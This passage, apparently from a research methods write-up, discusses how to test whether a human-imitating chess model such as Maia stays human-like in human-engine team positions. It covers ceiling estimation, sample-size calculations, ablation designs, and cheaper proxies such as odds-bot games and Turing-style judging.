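If there are 30 legal moves, a random guess is right 3.3% of the time. A clone with 55% accuracy is then 91% complete if the ceiling is 60%. If its accuracy is 38% and the ceiling is 40%, it is 95% complete, so it captures a larger share of what is predictable even though its accuracy is 17 points lower. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a leading theory of how people value gambles was 95% complete, while the best model they tried for how people produce random sequences was 24% complete. They also showed that a model's completeness depends on which questions the experimenters choose, which is another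 reason to compare matched sets.

### Estimating the ceiling from a few answers

Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the lowest possible error by using some people's answers to predict other people's answers to the same question. This works well only when many people have answered each question. In chess, ordinary game records provide enough moves per position mainly for openings. *Comparing Typical Opening Move Choices Made by Humans and Chess Engines*, for example, compares the full spread of choices in opening positions, leaving out moves with fewer than ten games.

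With only a few answers, the estimate of the ceiling can be badly wrong in either direction. Suppose people split 40/30/30, so the true ceiling is 40%, and three of them answer. The most popular answer's share among the three averages 63%, because people often agree by chance. If researchers instead use the most popular answer to predict a fourth person's move, they will be right only 34% of the time.

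Small samples also make entropy look too low, by about (K − 1) / 2N for K plausible moves and N answers. With 20 answers, the error is about 0.05 for three plausible moves and 0.13 for six. If team positions offer more plausible moves than human positions, the clone could seem to drift when it hasn't.

A squared measure of distance avoids this bias with just two answers per position. If pₐ is the share of people who choose move a, and qₐ is the clone's probability for it:

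Σₐ (pₐ − qₐ)² = Σₐ pₐ² − 2 Σₐ pₐqₐ + Σₐ qₐ²

The first term on the right is the chance that two people choose the same move, which researchers can estimate from how often pairs of players agree. The second is twice the average probability that the clone assigns to people's moves, and the third depends only on the clone. For the 60/30/10 clone and people who split 40/30/30, the result is 0.34 − 0.72 + 0.46 = 0.08.

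The estimate for any one position is very noisy, but the noise largely cancels out over thousands of positions. The measure gives little weight to rare moves, so researchers should also compare how often people and the clone blunder.

Even one answer per position allows a calibration check. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) compares the probability that Maia 1900 gives its top move with how often people played that move. If people played moves that Maia gave a 60% probability 60% of the time in human games but only 45% of the time in team positions, Maia's probabilities would be less reliable there. But good calibration doesn't prove a clone is human-like, because its probabilities can be right on average while missing differences between positions.

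### How many positions the test needs

For a comparison of two accuracy rates, p₁ and p₂, the standard formula for the number of positions in each set is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. For a fall from 55% to 52%, n is about 4,300, if the positions are independent.

Positions from the same game are usually somewhat alike, which raises the number by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of positions per game and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 20 positions per game and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1.38:

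| Fall in accuracy | Independent positions per set | With 20 positions per game |
|---|---|---|
| 55% to 45% | 390 | 540 |
| 55% to 52% | 4,300 | 6,000 |
| 55% to 54% | 38,900 | 53,700 |

The correlation of 0.02 is an assumption that a pilot study should check. If it is 0.05, detecting a fall to 52% would take about 8,500 positions per set.

Computer games and recorded human games are easy to obtain, so it makes sense to take one position from each game and avoid the increase. Collecting human answers would take the most work. Two answers for each of 8,600 positions, at ten seconds per answer, would take players about 48 hours in total. One player's answers may also resemble each other, so many players should share the work.

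These numbers apply to raw accuracy. Excess log loss and squared distance may need larger or smaller samples, depending on how much they vary between positions, which the pilot could also measure. Researchers should decide in advance how much drift would matter, because a non-significant result doesn't prove there is no drift. With 4,300 positions per set, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy still extends about 2 points either way.

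### Separating the causes

If the clone does match people less well in team positions, the next step is to find out why. Changing one player at a time would separate the effects of the partner, the opponent and the clone's own moves:

| Source of positions | Comparison | Effect it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Clone against itself | Human games | The clone's own moves |
| Clone and Leela against the clone | Clone against itself | The partner |
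| Clone against Stockfish | Clone against itself | The opponent |
| Clone and Leela against Stockfish | All of the above | Any extra effect of partner and opponent together |

Researchers should report these comparisons both with and without matching, because a partner may cause drift by changing the material or the evaluation, and matching would hide that part of its effect.

To isolate the effect of history, researchers can keep the board fixed and change only the earlier positions in the model's input. Dziwniel and Lu did the equivalent with time. They took positions where people were nearly out of time and changed their model's input to show plenty left. The model's blunder rate fell from 11.4% to 9.0%. For Maia-3, researchers could hide the history or replace it with a plausible sequence of human moves that leads to the same position.

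A similar experiment is needed with the players. Some could see the preceding moves, others could see only the board, and some could be told that an engine had made several of those moves. If this information changes their choices, part of the mismatch comes from their response to the engine.

Results should also be broken down by kind of position, such as by pawn structure or material balance. Fukushima and Puphal offer a useful precedent from Hanabi. When they derived categories from the data, they used half of the games to define them and the other half to calculate results, so that they didn't test a pattern on the games that had suggested it. They also split the difference between two groups of players into two parts. Applied to chess, the split is:

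Team error − human-position error = Σₖ tₖ(eₖ,team − eₖ,human) + Σₖ (tₖ − hₖ)eₖ,human

Here tₖ and hₖ are the shares of kind k in team and human games, and the e terms are the clone's errors on that kind. The first sum measures how much worse the clone gets within each kind. The second measures how much of the difference comes from team games containing more of the kinds the clone already handles badly.

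A breakdown by rarity is important because the Hanabi clone kept a common convention but lost several rare ones. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, sorted positions into three levels of familiarity:

- positions that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games
- positions reached by 20 random half-moves and absent from that database
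- boards with pieces placed on random squares

The language models that Pleiss and colleagues tested played worse as positions became less familiar. But the study had no human baseline, and they acknowledge that people might get worse too. Their levels of familiarity are also too coarse for team games, since most ordinary middlegames are missing from any database. Counting how often a combination of material and pawn structure appears in the clone's own training games would be more informative. Each category needs its own large sample, so a study should choose only a few.

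### Cheaper substitutes

Games that people have played against superhuman bots already provide some data. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes bots that give people a chance by starting without some of their pieces, such as both knights. The title of a forum thread, *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, suggests there may be about a million such games. Running Maia on the human moves would give an early indication of the opponent's effect.

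These games have several flaws as evidence. The missing pieces make the positions unusual from the start, and nobody shares control of the human side. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who keep winning may stop or choose a harder challenge, and that people may play too fast because the bot does. One user played more than a thousand games.

A contributor to the forum thread explains that the bots train by playing against a human-like network, which helps them find moves that people are likely to miss. If that network is Maia or something similar, the bots may favour positions where Maia's predictions exaggerate human mistakes. Maia could then look less human-like than it would in an ordinary team game.

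Human games that a model's developers left out of training are another ready source. Maia-3 trained only on blitz games and never saw positions from after a player's clock had dropped below 30 seconds. Dziwniel and Lu tested it on games that included faster formats and time trouble, and compared it with their own model of about the same size, which had trained on such games and could see the clock:

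| Test positions | Maia-3 | Model with clock |
|---|---|---|
| The kind Maia-3 trained on | 57.5% | 57.9% |
| All positions, including fast games and time trouble | 55.5% | 56.8% |

With less than 5% of the time left, the gap grew to 4.9 points. The ceiling is at least as high as the better model's score, so Maia-3 was at least about 4.9 points below the ceiling in these positions. Giving the better model clock data from random positions shrank the gap by 4.3 points. Most of that model's advantage therefore came from knowing the clock, so the gap is better evidence about missing information than about unusual positions.

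Another option is to reweight ordinary human games so that they resemble team games. Researchers would train a classifier to tell which type of game a position came from, use its output to estimate the density ratio, and weight each human position by that ratio when averaging the clone's loss. In the earlier example, where an unusual kind of position makes up 1% of human play and 20% of team play, 10,000 weighted positions would be about as informative as 2,150 unweighted ones. The method can't cover positions that never occur in human games. It also assumes that people choose moves the same way however a position arose, and it doesn't reveal the ceiling.

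Researchers can score how novel a position is to a clone without collecting human moves. They could measure how far the network's internal representation of the position is from its representations of the training positions, or how much several separately trained clones disagree about the position. These scores don't measure error directly, because a clone may imitate people well in an unfamiliar position, and several clones may share the same mistake. The scores are most useful for choosing which positions to show people, once researchers have checked on human games that higher scores predict larger errors by the clone.

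Shoresh and Loewenstein's count of human habits would be more informative if it used 1900-rated players as the reference instead of Leela, in the same positions or at least matched ones. Dziwniel and Lu's comparison of blunder rates is a check of this kind. Such counts need far fewer answers per position than a full comparison of probabilities, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

Finally, judges can try to tell the clone from a person. In *Turing Tests in Chess*, participants played several opponents without knowing which were machines. They usually identified full-strength Stockfish but often mistook Maia for a human. Maia Chess runs an online version, Bot-or-Not, in which users study a game and guess which player was the bot. Neither test focuses on team positions, and judges may miss a habit that the clone shows only slightly more often than people do.

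A stricter version would show judges a team position and one move, chosen half the time by a person and half the time by sampling from the clone's probabilities. Even a judge who knew both sets of probabilities exactly could be right only this often:

Best possible success rate = 50% + half the misplaced probability

If judges were right 60% of the time, at least 20% of the clone's probability would be misplaced on average. A success rate of 50% would prove much less, because the judges might have missed the differences.
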